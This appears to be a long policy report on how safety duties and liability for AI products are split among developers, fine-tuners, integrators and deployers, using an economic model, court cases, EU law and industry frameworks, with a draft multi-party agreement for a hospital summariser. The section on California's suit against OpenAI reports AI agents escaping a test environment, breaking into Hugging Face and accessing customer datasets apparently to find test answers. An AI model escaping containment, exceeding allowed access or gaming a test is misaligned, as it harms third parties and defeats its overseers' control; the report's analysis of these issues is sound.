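The model treats safety as a single number that starts at zero. The developer raises it to b₀. The specialist then raises it to b₁, which is the safety of the finished product. The product earns revenue of r × b₁, so a safer product earns more. The companies agree beforehand that the developer will get a fraction d of the revenue and the specialist the rest. Their profits are:

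Developer: d·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²

Specialist: (1 − d)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²

The numbers c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety work is for each company. The cost rises with the square of the amount of work, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Either company can withdraw, and then neither earns anything.

Suppose r = c₀ = c₁ = 1 and the two companies split revenue equally, so d = 0.5. The specialist moves last. If it adds an amount x of safety, it earns 0.5x in extra revenue and pays x². Its profit is highest when 0.5 = 2x, so it adds 0.25, however much the developer has contributed. The developer can predict this, and the same calculation leads it to contribute 0.25 as well. The finished product has a safety of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

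Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49 and asks nothing of the developer. The product's safety then falls from the 0.5 the companies already achieve to 0.49, because the developer can stop working on safety altogether. The specialist must go from 0 to 0.49 alone, which costs 0.49² = 0.2401. Its share of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a profit of 0.0049, which is better than withdrawing. The developer earns 0.245 without spending anything, compared with 0.1875 before the rule.

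The fall is small because this floor is close to what the companies did voluntarily. A lower floor can reduce safety more. A developer that does nothing earns half the floor, so it stops investing once half the floor exceeds 0.1875, which happens when the floor is above 0.375. A floor just above 0.375 would cut the product's safety by a quarter, while one below 0.375 would have no effect.

Before the rule, the specialist added 0.25 however much work the developer did, so any work the developer skipped made the product less safe and reduced the developer's revenue. Under the rule, the specialist has to make up the difference, so the developer saves the whole cost of its own work and loses only a little revenue.

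These figures assume the split stays equal. In Laufer and colleagues' own calculation, the companies know about the rule when they negotiate and choose the split that gives them the highest total profit. The developer then takes 87.75% of the revenue, contributes 0.245 and earns about 0.37, while the specialist earns nothing. Safety again ends at 0.49. The researchers prove that, with costs of this form, every split that gives both companies a share has some weak floor that will backfire. In their simulations, the range of harmful floors is wider when the developer gets more of the revenue.

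### Why two rules can help both companies

Suppose the regulator instead requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to deliver 1. Each company adds 0.5 and earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5² = 0.25. The product is twice as safe as without any rule, and both companies earn more.

| Rule | Developer's safety, b₀ | Product's safety, b₁ | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
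| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Floor of 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.5 and 1 on the two companies | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both companies would gain from this agreement, but without a regulator the specialist would have a reason to break it. Once the developer has brought safety to 0.5, the specialist does best by adding only 0.25, which gives it a profit of 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The developer is left with a profit of 0.125, less than if it had never made the agreement. Laufer and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two players both end up worse off because neither can rely on the other. The floors act as a commitment device, forcing each company to keep a promise it would otherwise break.

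The researchers suggest this may help explain why some AI companies call for regulation. Another possible reason is that large companies can afford to comply with rules more easily than their rivals can, but this can't be tested in a model with only one developer.

The third row of the table, which follows from the same formulas, shows that a rule on the specialist alone doesn't have to reduce safety. The specialist can't afford to reach 1 by itself, because that would cost 1 and bring in only 0.5. So the developer contributes about 0.29, just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing. The product is as safe as with two floors, but the developer takes all the profit. A real specialist in that position would have no money left for anything the rule didn't require, such as monitoring the product after launch.

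A contract could also serve as the commitment device if it specified what each company must deliver and a court could check whether it had. A carmaker and its supplier can write such a contract for a part with measurable requirements, but it is harder to write one for "a safe model".

### What the model leaves out

The most doubtful assumption is that customers pay more for a safer product. Hospital D can't easily tell a summariser with a safety of 0.49 from one with a safety of 1, so it may pay the same for both. A lower r represents this in the model. If r is 0.5 instead of 1, the companies produce a safety of only 0.25 without a rule, and the two floors reduce each company's profit to zero. If r is any lower, both withdraw. The finding that regulation can make everyone better off therefore depends on customers recognising a safer product and paying more for it.

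In the economic model, the specialist can only add to safety, but B's fine-tuning might reduce it, as the experiments on harmless training data found. The specialist in the economic model can also make up for anything the developer leaves out, if it spends enough. In reality, C can filter a badly trained AI model's answers but can't retrain it, so the loss from a developer's neglect could be larger than in the economic model.

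The analysis also assumes that the regulator knows exactly how safe the model was when the developer handed it over and how safe the product is now, and that no company breaks the rule. In practice, no regulator can measure a language model's safety with a single number. A real minimum standard would be a list of tests, which companies might pass without making the product safer in other ways.

Laufer and colleagues relax some of the assumptions by giving an example with three specialists and by letting companies invest in performance as well as safety. For the performance version, they solved nearly 50,000 combinations of rules and revenue splits and found both the backfiring and the mutual gains, so these effects are unlikely to come from one convenient set of numbers. But every combination uses the same kind of cost and revenue formulas, and the researchers have no data from real companies.

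The model is best read as a warning that it matters which companies a safety rule covers. The EU's duties on finished products set a minimum standard of the kind the model describes, and the lighter duties on most companies that develop or fine-tune AI models may not be enough to stop them from leaving safety work to companies downstream. Whether they do will depend on what they lose when a product fails. If customers don't pay extra for safety, the threat of having to pay damages might give companies a reason to provide it.

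### An airline that blamed its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for a refund. The airline refused, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

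In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives said, including its chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Rivers also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but did not give the tribunal a copy. The tribunal ordered it to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

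This result is good for customers. Moffatt could sue the company that used the chatbot without finding out who had built it or trained its model. But the tribunal didn't mention a supplier in its decision, and Air Canada didn't tell it what kind of chatbot it was. The case therefore doesn't indicate whether an airline could recover the money from a supplier whose software caused the error.

The sum is also far too small to pay for much testing. Most people who lose a few hundred dollars to a wrong answer will not spend months pursuing a claim, so the airline's expected cost per error is lower still. A small-claims tribunal's ruling doesn't bind other courts, though a company would now be unwise to repeat Air Canada's argument.

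### Google and Character.AI

A much more serious case tested whether a claim could reach further up the supply chain. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app from Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

Google did not run the app. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, but Google refused to release it publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two left in 2021 to start their own company. Google later supplied it with cloud computing, and in August 2024 Google licensed its model and rehired both founders in a $2.7 billion deal. This is Garcia's account, which the court had to treat as true at that stage of the case.

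In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed Garcia to pursue Google on two grounds, one of which was the claim that Google had made a component of the product. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in integrating a component into the product and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

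The court held that Google would not be a substantial participant merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the app's model was first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing hardware. Such involvement could amount to substantial participation. The judge contrasted it with an earlier case in which designing car seats together with the carmaker Saturn was not enough to make a supplier a substantial participant.

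The second ground was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. A company is not liable if it should have known but didn't, or if it only provided a routine service. Garcia alleged that Google's employees had studied the dangers of its models and that its cloud services were tailored to Character Technologies. The court found these allegations sufficient for the claim to continue.

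Google rejected the ruling. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a spokesperson said that the companies were entirely separate and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it historic that Google could be liable as a component maker.

The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided who was right. Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reported that the documents described a mediated settlement in principle and gave no amounts. The court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

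The May 2025 order matters to other suppliers because it allowed a claim against a company that neither sold nor ran the app. But the two grounds could discourage safety research and close cooperation. If knowledge is a condition of liability, a supplier's research into the dangers of its model can become evidence against it, and a supplier that never looked may be safer in court. Close cooperation carries a similar risk, because a developer that studies C's product and helps adapt the model to hospitals takes a larger part in the integration than one that sells access to any paying customer.

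Neither effect is certain. A developer that ignores obvious dangers might still be liable for a defective component, since that liability doesn't depend on what it knew. Close cooperation should also prevent some accidents and therefore some lawsuits. But a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to avoid working closely with the others, whereas carmakers and suppliers do the opposite under a development interface agreement.

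Other courts have allowed claims against suppliers on different legal grounds. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US federal court in 2024 let a plaintiff proceed with a claim that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. That ruling also did not decide whether the supplier was liable.

### California's case against OpenAI

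A developer can also cause harm before it sells a model to anyone. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which summarises the state's allegations, reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The agents gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face said they appeared to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

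California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

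OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

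The state relies on one law that prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices and another that concerns public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a community shares. Neither theory requires a defective product or a chain of companies, so OpenAI has no customer to blame. Florida's lawsuit, by contrast, mainly targets a finished product. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that Florida accuses the company of violating product liability law and treats ChatGPT as defective.

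California's fines alone might do little to change OpenAI's incentives. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000. A different way of counting could produce a much larger total. But the state also asks the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices under a binding order. An order to test models in a properly isolated environment could prevent harm without a victim having to sue first.

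### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has changed its law so that people harmed by software can claim compensation more easily. The revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

The directive expressly counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence. Blycha and colleagues note that courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. C therefore could not defend an omitted allergy just by pointing out that nobody had programmed the summariser to omit it.

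If a company builds a defective component into its product and the component makes the product defective, the component's maker is liable alongside that company. The component can be software, so a patient in the EU could have a claim against C for the summariser and against A or B for the model inside it. If more than one of them is liable, the patient can collect the full amount from any of those liable. A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's maker. A could use this defence if its model read the notes correctly but C's software had cut out the page that listed the allergy.

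Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control also becomes liable as its manufacturer. The directive's rules are the same whether the summariser is a medical device or an office tool, although that distinction decides who must report an injury under the EU's other rules.

For the companies upstream, this comes closer to the two floors in Laufer and colleagues' game than a rule for the finished product alone would. But it applies only after an injury, and the patient still has to suspect the software. The directive helps the patient by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence, and by presuming a defect in some cases where a company refuses. It also has a large exception for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a hospital used a product built on a model supplied this way, an injured patient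 could claim only against the companies that sold the product.

### Contract terms that pass the loss on

Companies can agree among themselves which of them finally pays when someone is injured. Software suppliers commonly use three kinds of clause to limit what they might have to pay. A disclaimer states that the supplier doesn't promise the product will be accurate or suitable for a particular purpose. A liability cap sets the most a customer can recover, often the fees it paid in the past year. An indemnity obliges the customer to reimburse the supplier if someone else sues over the customer's use of the product.

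Suppose C pays A $60,000 a year for access to its model. A's terms cap its liability at one year's fees, and C indemnifies A against claims about the summariser. A patient is injured and a court sets the damages at $2 million.

| Who the patient sues | What happens next | A's final cost | C's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C pays $2 million and recovers at most $60,000 from A | Up to $60,000 | At least $1.94 million |
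| A | A pays $2 million and C reimburses it | Nothing | $2 million |
| A, but C is bankrupt | A pays $2 million and recovers nothing | $2 million | Nothing it can pay |

Now suppose A could have found the fault with a $200,000 test and prevented a loss ten times as large. But if the customer is solvent, A saves at most $60,000 by running it. C has good reason to want the test, but it may not know the test is needed and can't run it without access to A's training data. The contract creates an accountability gap by putting the loss on the company that can't prevent it.

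In principle, C could offer to pay A for the test. A would accept anything above its cost, and both would be better off. But C is a small customer on standard terms, and hundreds of other customers would benefit from the same test without contributing, so each might wait for another to pay.

A has a good argument for capping its liability, however. It may not know whether a customer that pays $60,000 a year is summarising sales meetings or patients' records. If it accepted unlimited liability for every use, it would have to charge everyone more, including customers whose mistakes are harmless. C knows what its product is for, chooses its customers and can insure against that specific risk. A cap is reasonable for risks that depend mainly on C's choices, but much harder to justify for a fault in A's training, which C cannot see or repair.

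Suppliers sometimes accept a risk on behalf of their customers. Since 2023, Microsoft has offered to defend business customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright suits over the assistants' output, provided the customers use its safeguards. A supplier could conceivably make a similar promise about specified safety faults, though Microsoft could estimate the cost of copyright suits more easily than the cost of injuries.

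These clauses bind only the companies that sign them. The patient has no contract with A, so A's disclaimer can't take away the patient's claim. The EU directive also forbids companies to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person by contract, but it leaves them largely free to divide the loss among themselves. It specifically allows a company that builds software into its product to agree not to recover money from the software's maker, if the maker is a small business. B might ask for this, since one serious injury could bankrupt it. C would then need another way to make sure that B tested its work.

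### Should every contributor be liable?

The strongest reason to make every company in the chain liable is that the patient can't work out what each one contributed to the harm. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes a chain much like the hospital's, in which every company makes deliberate choices that shape the result, from what the model is trained to achieve to who may use it. Hilbert would assign responsibility according to how much each company's decisions shaped the harmful output and how foreseeable that kind of harm was.

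Each company's share of responsibility is hard to prove. Suppose a judge nevertheless attributes 50% of a $2 million loss to C, 30% to A and 20% to B. If each company owes only its own share and B is bankrupt, the patient cannot recover $400,000 of it. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $2 million from A or C, which then has to pursue the others for their shares. This rule seems fairer, because A and C chose to do business in this chain and the patient did not. It also gives them a reason to check whether B is competent and insured before they work with it.

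Hilbert would go further and shift some of the burden of proof. If a system causes harm of a foreseeable kind, the court would presume a defect, and the company would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This is sensible because the company, not the patient, has the training records. Companies would also gain less from not knowing their models' risks, because a company that had never tested its model would have little evidence to show the court.

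The main objection is that a company could have to pay for something it couldn't control. If A is the richest company in the chain, patients will sue A, even when C removed the filters or D ignored a warning. Hilbert accepts that a developer should owe less when a company downstream strips out its safeguards. But A would still have to argue this in court, perhaps hundreds of times. It might decide that hospitals aren't worth the trouble and forbid medical use. That would take a good model away from careful integrators and wouldn't necessarily stop careless ones from using it.

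Blycha and colleagues make a similar point about deployers. They consider it an open question whether a company that deploys an AI agent should be liable even when it is not at fault, and warn that this liability would discourage companies from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure against it. They are promoting their own system for registering and controlling agents, so they have an interest in describing the problem as unmanageable without one. Still, insurers can't easily price a policy for a model that may change next month.

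Companies may also do too little safety work if they always divide a loss in fixed shares. Suppose A, B and C would each pay a third of the $2 million, and any of them could prevent the injury with a test costing $800,000. The test is worthwhile for the group, but it would save the company that runs it only about $667,000, so none of them runs it. The same problem arises in Laufer and colleagues' game, where each company pays the full cost of its safety work and gets only part of the benefit. Joint and several liability doesn't solve the problem if the companies later divide the loss among themselves in the same fixed shares.

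Dividing liability by fault can remove the incentive to leave safety work to others. If B would have to bear the whole $2 million loss for skipping a test that was its job, B would spend the $800,000 to run it. But this works only if a court can determine whose job the test was. If no contract or standard assigned it, B can argue that C should have done it, and C can argue the same about A. Making all the companies liable ensures that someone pays the patient, but it does not by itself establish which company should run the test.

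Some harms may never be traceable to one company's mistake. For these, Hilbert points to existing funds that spread the cost. The United States taxes every vaccine dose to compensate people who may have been injured, and nuclear operators must contribute to a common insurance pool. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. An AI fund could pay a patient without years of litigation over which of four companies lost the allergy information. But it would need to charge careless companies more than careful ones, because a flat levy would give B no reason to start testing its model.

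## Proposed ways to divide the duties, and a worked agreement

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is the most direct attempt to settle in advance which company must do what. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is a project in which technology companies write security guidance together. The framework's contributors include Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM (CoSAI, 2026), so some of the companies that helped divide the duties also develop models.

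### Exactly one accountable party

The framework's central rule is "exactly one accountable party per activity". To apply it, a company first divides its AI product into five layers.

| Layer | What it covers | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| AI business and usage | Regulation, company policy, training of users | D |
| AI information | Data, and who or what may use it | Mainly D |
| AI application | The product, its filters and its connections to data | C |
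| AI platform | The services that run and fine-tune models | A or a cloud host |
| AI model provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | A, and perhaps B |

The company then names one party to answer for each component. CoSAI gives the example of a chatbot that leaks personal data after an attacker gives it hidden instructions. Each company answers for duties it has the power to perform. The model developer answers for how easily the model follows such instructions and for documenting known weaknesses. The host answers for keeping customers' systems separate, and the integrator for the filters and access controls. The deployer answers for deciding which data the chatbot could reach and for having incident procedures.

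CoSAI applies the rule to 17 components in four detailed tables, and every row has exactly one accountable party. A fifth table similarly divides accountability for the texts that a model receives. If a hospital buys finished software, the integrator is accountable for the system prompt and for the documents that the software retrieves. So if C's software cuts the page that lists the allergy before the text reaches the model, C is accountable.

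The rule holds less well elsewhere in the document. One matrix combines the five layers with four ways of buying AI, from finished software to bare computing power. In 11 of the 20 combinations, the customer's entry is "Shared". CoSAI defines this as both parties having "defined, complementary obligations", so a shared entry needn't be an accountability gap, but the customer has to look elsewhere to find out what those obligations are. The provider's entry is "Provider-managed" in all 20, including seven in which the customer's is "Customer-owned". Under CoSAI's definitions, the provider in those seven owns and operates a layer for which the customer is fully accountable.

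CoSAI explicitly makes an exception to its rule for the most autonomous AI agents. It grades agents from L0, which only give information, to L5, which make decisions across several fields that people review only afterwards. At L4 and L5, the company that supplies the agent platform has "shared accountability" with the integrator. People supervise these agents least, so a dispute over who should have stopped one could do the most damage.

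The entry on fine-tuning is the hardest to apply to the hospital case. It makes the application developer responsible and the model provider accountable, meaning that the developer does the work and the provider answers for it. CoSAI's definition of a model provider includes companies that "significantly modify existing models for distribution". If B's medical training counts as significant, B answers for it; otherwise, A answers for training on data it may never have seen. In another table, CoSAI lists fine-tuning decisions among the duties of a customer that rents a platform. A could reasonably be accountable for offering a safe fine-tuning service, but B should be accountable for how it uses the service.

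In its announcement, CoSAI says a hospital must be able to show who validated an AI diagnostic tool and what process they followed when the underlying model was updated. The framework helps show who validated the tool, because C is accountable for the product's design and safety systems. But none of the 17 rows covers retesting a finished product after someone changes the model.

CoSAI also leaves the consequences of a failure to the law and to contracts, because it is a voluntary group and can't fine anyone. It advises companies to make sure their contracts provide a remedy. A hospital can immediately use CoSAI's list of evidence to demand from suppliers. A model developer should provide at least a model card (a short account of what the model is for and where it fails), documents on training data, evaluations of bias, and the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make the model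 misbehave. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act doesn't clearly entitle C to the red-teaming results.

### Security tests and alignment tests

A security test is used to check whether an attacker can make a model misbehave, so a summariser that leaves a rare allergy out of a summary could pass every security test. An alignment test is also used to check whether the model behaves as intended when nobody is attacking it.

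CoSAI expects model developers to validate safety and document a model's limitations, but the tests it describes for models, platforms and applications are mostly red teaming against known attacks. Its tests for agents come closer to addressing alignment. Companies must test every quarter whether a person can override an agent that works under supervision, and test the off switch of a highly autonomous agent monthly or after each deployment. These tests are valuable, but they don't check whether an agent will do something that makes people want to stop it.

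The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security standards, has a much longer catalogue of safeguards, with 247 controls in 18 domains. It gives separate guidance to five roles: model provider, application provider, orchestrated service provider (which connects models and tools into a service), cloud provider and customer. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) includes one domain of 13 controls for the security of the model itself, including protection against tampering, hidden instructions and theft of weights.

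The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) presents alignment as a way to keep a model consistent and make it less susceptible to attack. It says developers should use "forward and backward alignment techniques", which roughly means training a model to behave as intended and then checking that it does. A different control, more useful for the hospital, requires companies to check that a model's documentation still matches the model, and suggests "full model behavior validation", with new checks after an update. This validation could include the test B ought to run after fine-tuning. But the guidance is the same for model, application and orchestration companies, so each could wait for another to run the test.

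Bregkou also compares the matrix with the EU's AI Act. Of the 247 controls, 50 have a full counterpart in the Act, 112 a partial one and 85 none, mainly because the Act doesn't prescribe things like data centre security. The comparison doesn't measure how much of the Act the matrix covers, so a company that implements all 247 controls can't assume that it complies with the Act.

The Cloud Security Alliance has announced that it is working on an extension closer to alignment, which will cover loss of human oversight and uncontrolled behaviour. According to *The Catastrophic Risk Annex*, the first phase, planned for June to September 2026, was to turn such scenarios into controls on agents' autonomy, tools and containment. The alliance plans to have auditors try the controls on real systems in 2027 and to publish the final version that December. The extension is about catastrophes, so it probably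 won't help hospital D with allergies.

An older proposal, which the non-profit Partnership on AI developed after its 2024 workshop on open models, deals with testing more directly. It lists 15 safety measures and names primary and secondary actors for each. The model developer is the primary actor for safety and misuse evaluations, and fine-tuners and integrators are secondary. One suggested test is for the developer to fine-tune its own model to behave as badly as possible, to learn what others could do with it. Partnership on AI also distinguished deliberate misuse from "reckless use", which results from misguided or uninformed actions. A fine-tuner that unknowingly weakens a model's safeguards fits this definition of reckless use.

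Partnership on AI, a non-profit, adopted the same division in a November 2024 expansion of its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), which had previously concentrated on model developers. But a secondary actor only "should consider, adapt, or support" a measure, so B could consider retesting its model, decide against it and still comply.

Teichmann starts from four principles, control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, instead of a list of tasks. For testing, this means the developer looks for general hazards before release, the integrator validates the model for its own product, and the deployer watches how it performs. Teichmann thinks a small fine-tuner may only need to document the model's limits and "test the narrower use", while the original developer makes the fundamental improvements.

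That would save B some money, but it would miss the misbehaviour on unrelated subjects that appeared in the fine-tuning experiments. Teichmann suggests settling unclear cases by asking who has both control and capability. For B's retest, these are split between two companies, because B controls the fine-tuning and A knows how to test for general misbehaviour. A workable solution is for A to write the questions and for B to run them and be accountable for the result.

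### Who watches the product and who responds

CoSAI names incident response as one of the main problems its framework should solve, because companies blame each other when nobody has assigned the steps. But its entry on the subject is a sample prompt, "Who owns detection, containment, eradication, and lessons learned?", which CoSAI suggests a company give to a language model along with the framework. A and C could both do this and each get an answer that makes the other responsible.

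No row in CoSAI's tables covers monitoring a finished product for faults. The row that seems most relevant concerns employees who use outside AI tools at work.

The Cloud Security Alliance gives more practical advice. It says model developers should be ready to withdraw a model that produces harmful outputs, and every company should include its suppliers in rehearsals. Service agreements should cover logging, audits, notice of updates that affect performance, rollback to the previous version, and remedies for harmful outputs. All of this would help C. But the alliance also tells developers to write guidance that lists "usage monitoring" and "incident response" among the customer's responsibilities. This is the wrong default for a model that A runs on its own service, because only a company that can compare many customers will notice a rare fault.

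| Proposal | Retest after fine-tuning | Watching the product | Responding to incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Model provider accountable; application developer does the work | No row for finished products | Deployer keeps procedures; a sample prompt asks who does what |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Behaviour checks after updates, by several roles | Developer and integrator watch performance; customer watches usage | Every role prepares; developers' guidance leaves response to customers |
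| Partnership on AI (2024) | Developer first; fine-tuner and integrator second | Developer and integrator first; fine-tuner and host second | Developer and host first; fine-tuner second |
| Teichmann | Fine-tuner tests its narrower use | Mainly the deployer | Deployer stops using the product; developer gives warnings and helps with repairs |

### A draft agreement for hospital D

The proposals contain most of the parts of the kind of agreement carmakers sign with suppliers under ISO 26262. The draft below is an illustration that no company has signed, and its numbers and deadlines are invented. It assumes that A runs the model on its own service, B fine-tunes it there, C builds the summariser on B's version, and D gives the summariser to its doctors. All four sign the same document, so C can hold A to its promises even though the two have no other contract.

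| Duty | Accountable | Evidence handed over | Assumption to check | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base tests | A | Results, pass marks and known weaknesses; questions that B can rerun | A doctor reads each summary before acting on it (D checks) | Before B starts fine-tuning |
| Retests after fine-tuning | B | Scores on A's questions and on medical ones, before and after | C will use the version and safety settings that B tested (C checks) | Before C receives each version |
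| Whole-product tests | C | Allergies missed in 950 test files; other errors by type | D's notes resemble the test files in length, language and scan quality (D checks a sample) | Before launch and before every change |
| Notice of model changes | A | What changed; test results for both versions; access to both | B, C and D can retest in the time allowed (each confirms yearly) | 90 days before A retires the old version |
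| Logs | C | Prompt, answer, instructions and model version for any summary in question | Logging is on for every route to the model (C checks monthly) | Keep for six months; hand over within one working day |
| Pooled fault reports | C | Number of cases by hospital, type of fault and model version, without patients' notes | Doctors report the faults they notice (D reviews 50 random summaries a month) | Monthly; within one working day if a patient could be harmed |
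| Shut-off | C | Time, reason and hospitals affected | Doctors can work without the summariser (D practises twice a year) | Two hours after one serious injury, or three confirmed missed allergies in a week |
| User notice | D | List of affected summaries from C; number checked so far from D | D can match each summary to a patient (D tests this yearly) | Doctors the same day; patients within five days |
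| Reports to authorities | C | One report that names A and B, copied to all signatories | C has classified the summariser correctly as a medical device or an office tool (C's lawyers check yearly) | Five working days, or sooner if the law requires it |

A gives 90 days' notice because the companies have to work in sequence. B needs perhaps 45 days to repeat its fine-tuning and tests, C then needs 30 to test the product, and D needs 15 to try it. With only 30 days' notice, A would retire the old version before C had received the new one. The notice period can't apply if A has to withdraw a dangerous model at once. A would then have to warn the other three at the same time and keep the withdrawn model available to diagnose the problem, but not for use with patients.

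C keeps logs for six months because a doctor may notice an omission long after the model produced the summary. Six months is also the minimum the AI Act sets for deployers of high-risk systems, as Teichmann notes. If C misses the deadline for a report to the authorities, D must make the report. This idea comes from American recall law. The agreement can't cancel any legal duty A or D has to report.

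Suppose a patient has a severe reaction to penicillin, and at nine on Monday morning D's pharmacist confirms that the allergy was in the notes but not in the summary. D switches the summariser off in its own wards and calls C. By eleven C has switched it off at every hospital and sent each one a list of summaries made by the same version, so doctors can start checking them that day. C takes the prompt from its log, finds that the page with the allergy did reach the model, and writes an artificial file that reproduces the error. B's test results show whether A's original model handled such files better. If it did, B must repair and retest its version before C can turn the product back on.

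The agreement also needs a penalty, since CoSAI's framework doesn't provide one. A simple clause could require a company that skips one of its duties to pay for the resulting harm, with no liability cap. A company that has done its duties and handed over honest results would keep its cap. Company A has to accept duties too, because in the economic model of Laufer and colleagues, a weak rule on the downstream company alone can make the product less safe.

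C is accountable for five of the nine duties, which may be too many. Reed and colleagues observe that companies adapting models for customers are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers. But C designed the product and has a contract with every hospital, and it can pay others to do some of the work. A company that can't afford that probably shouldn't sell software that doctors rely on for allergies.

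### Thousands of customers on standard terms

A large model developer can't negotiate nine duties with each of its thousands of customers, so it uses standard terms, which tend to protect the supplier. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) compares the terms of nine providers of AI coding tools. The providers consistently make the user responsible for whether the output is correct and lawful, disclaim warranties and limit their own liability, although the limits differ. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that risk management suffers when software companies pass responsibility to people who lack practical control.

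A doesn't have to negotiate in order to state its assumptions. It could publish a safety manual with its model, as a chip maker does for a part it develops before it knows the car. The manual might contain lines like these:

- We tested the model on English documents of up to 60 pages.
- We assume that a qualified person reads each answer before acting on it.
- We assume that the buyer checks critical facts, such as allergies, against another source.
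- Our safety results do not apply to a fine-tuned version until the buyer has rerun the enclosed questions.
- We will keep this version available for at least 90 days after announcing its replacement.

C would compare each line with its own product. If the product handles German notes or 200-page files, C would know that A's results don't cover them. A writes the manual once, so serving another thousand customers takes almost no extra work. The Cloud Security Alliance uses a similar method for security. According to Bregkou, a supplier answers a 320-question questionnaire, publishes the answers in a register and can have an outside auditor check its work. The same method could be used to share the results of alignment tests.

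Standard clauses could cover duties that need a promise from both sides, such as sharing fault reports. Teichmann wants the EU's AI Office to recommend clauses like those companies already use for data protection. These clauses would require developers to supply documentation, warn customers of newly discovered risks and help with repairs. The AI Act provides for voluntary terms of this kind, but the AI Office had not published any when *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) appeared in November. In the meantime, small companies can borrow from the Society for Computers and Law's sample clauses, or from model clauses that a group of public buyers drafted with the European Commission's support.

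The manual and the clauses don't give C any bargaining power, so part of the objection still holds. A could also write assumptions that no customer can meet. If A's manual assumed that a doctor compares every summary with the full notes, A would be well protected and the summariser would be pointless. A chip maker that tried this would risk losing a carmaker's business, but losing C would matter little to A. Someone other than A, such as a standards body or a regulator, would have to decide which assumptions are reasonable. And if A refuses to give 90 days' notice or accept liability for skipped tests, only a law or a very large customer is likely to make it agree.

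### Putting behaviour into a contract

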